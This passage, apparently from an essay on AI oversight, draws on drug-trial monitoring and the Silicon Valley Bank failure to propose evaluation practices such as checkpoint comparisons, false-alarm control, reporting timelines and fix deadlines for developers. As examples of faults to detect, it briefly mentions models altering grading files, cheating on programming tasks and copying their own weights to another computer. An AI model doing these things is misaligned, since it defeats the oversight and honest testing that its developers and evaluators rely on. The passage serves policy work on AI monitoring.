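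AI evaluators could sometimes create a similar comparison by running the same tasks on checkpoints from before and after a training phase. If the later checkpoint altered grading files far more often, they would have a reason to examine that phase even if they had never thought of this fault. They could not make such a comparison for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened once and had no comparison group.

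A broad search also produces false alarms. If evaluators ran 40 independent checks on a faultless model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^40). The FDA warns monitoring committees about the same problem. Evaluators can treat a surprising result as provisional and test it on transcripts they haven't yet used. This takes more time, but it gives them some of the discipline of a trial without requiring them to predict every fault.

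LIGHT also suggests that evaluators shouldn't publish running totals. A confident report on the Hugging Face break-in after the investigators' second visit, when most of the transcripts were still missing, could have been as misleading as Orexigen's patent. But waiting can be dangerous if people are already using the model. Monitoring committees accept weaker evidence when they stop a trial for harm, and evaluators could agree on similar rules before they start. For example, they might report within a day any sign that a model is copying its own weights to another computer, but wait for the full data before estimating how often a model cheats on programming tasks.

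### What AI oversight can learn from banking

Trials depend on someone acting on the committee's advice. A sponsor can reject the advice, but the FDA asks sponsors to report every recommendation about a drug's safety and can refuse to approve the drug. AI evaluators who report to a developer's board often have no such authority to back them up. Confidential filings with a regulator, such as California's risk summaries, don't solve this problem if nobody has to review them.

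Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that even a regulator with more power than an evaluator needs deadlines. An evaluator's agreement could give the developer 30 days to fix a serious fault in its monitoring. A developer that missed the deadline would have to stop using the affected agents for sensitive work until it fixed the fault. Someone outside the team responsible would have to approve any extension. Without these terms, a developer could accumulate findings for years, as the bank did, and describe each one as work in progress.

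Regulators and evaluators could also schedule two-way meetings in advance, perhaps every three months, each followed by a three-way meeting with the developer. The developer would then learn little from knowing that a two-way meeting had taken place, and an evaluator could mention a small worry without deciding whether it justified a special request.

The case for complete secrecy is weaker in AI than in banking because a developer has no depositors who can withdraw $42 billion in a day, although bad news could still drive away customers and investors. A developer could therefore publish how many serious findings were overdue and how long each had been open, without describing the faults. Customers and investors could then see whether it was fixing its problems.
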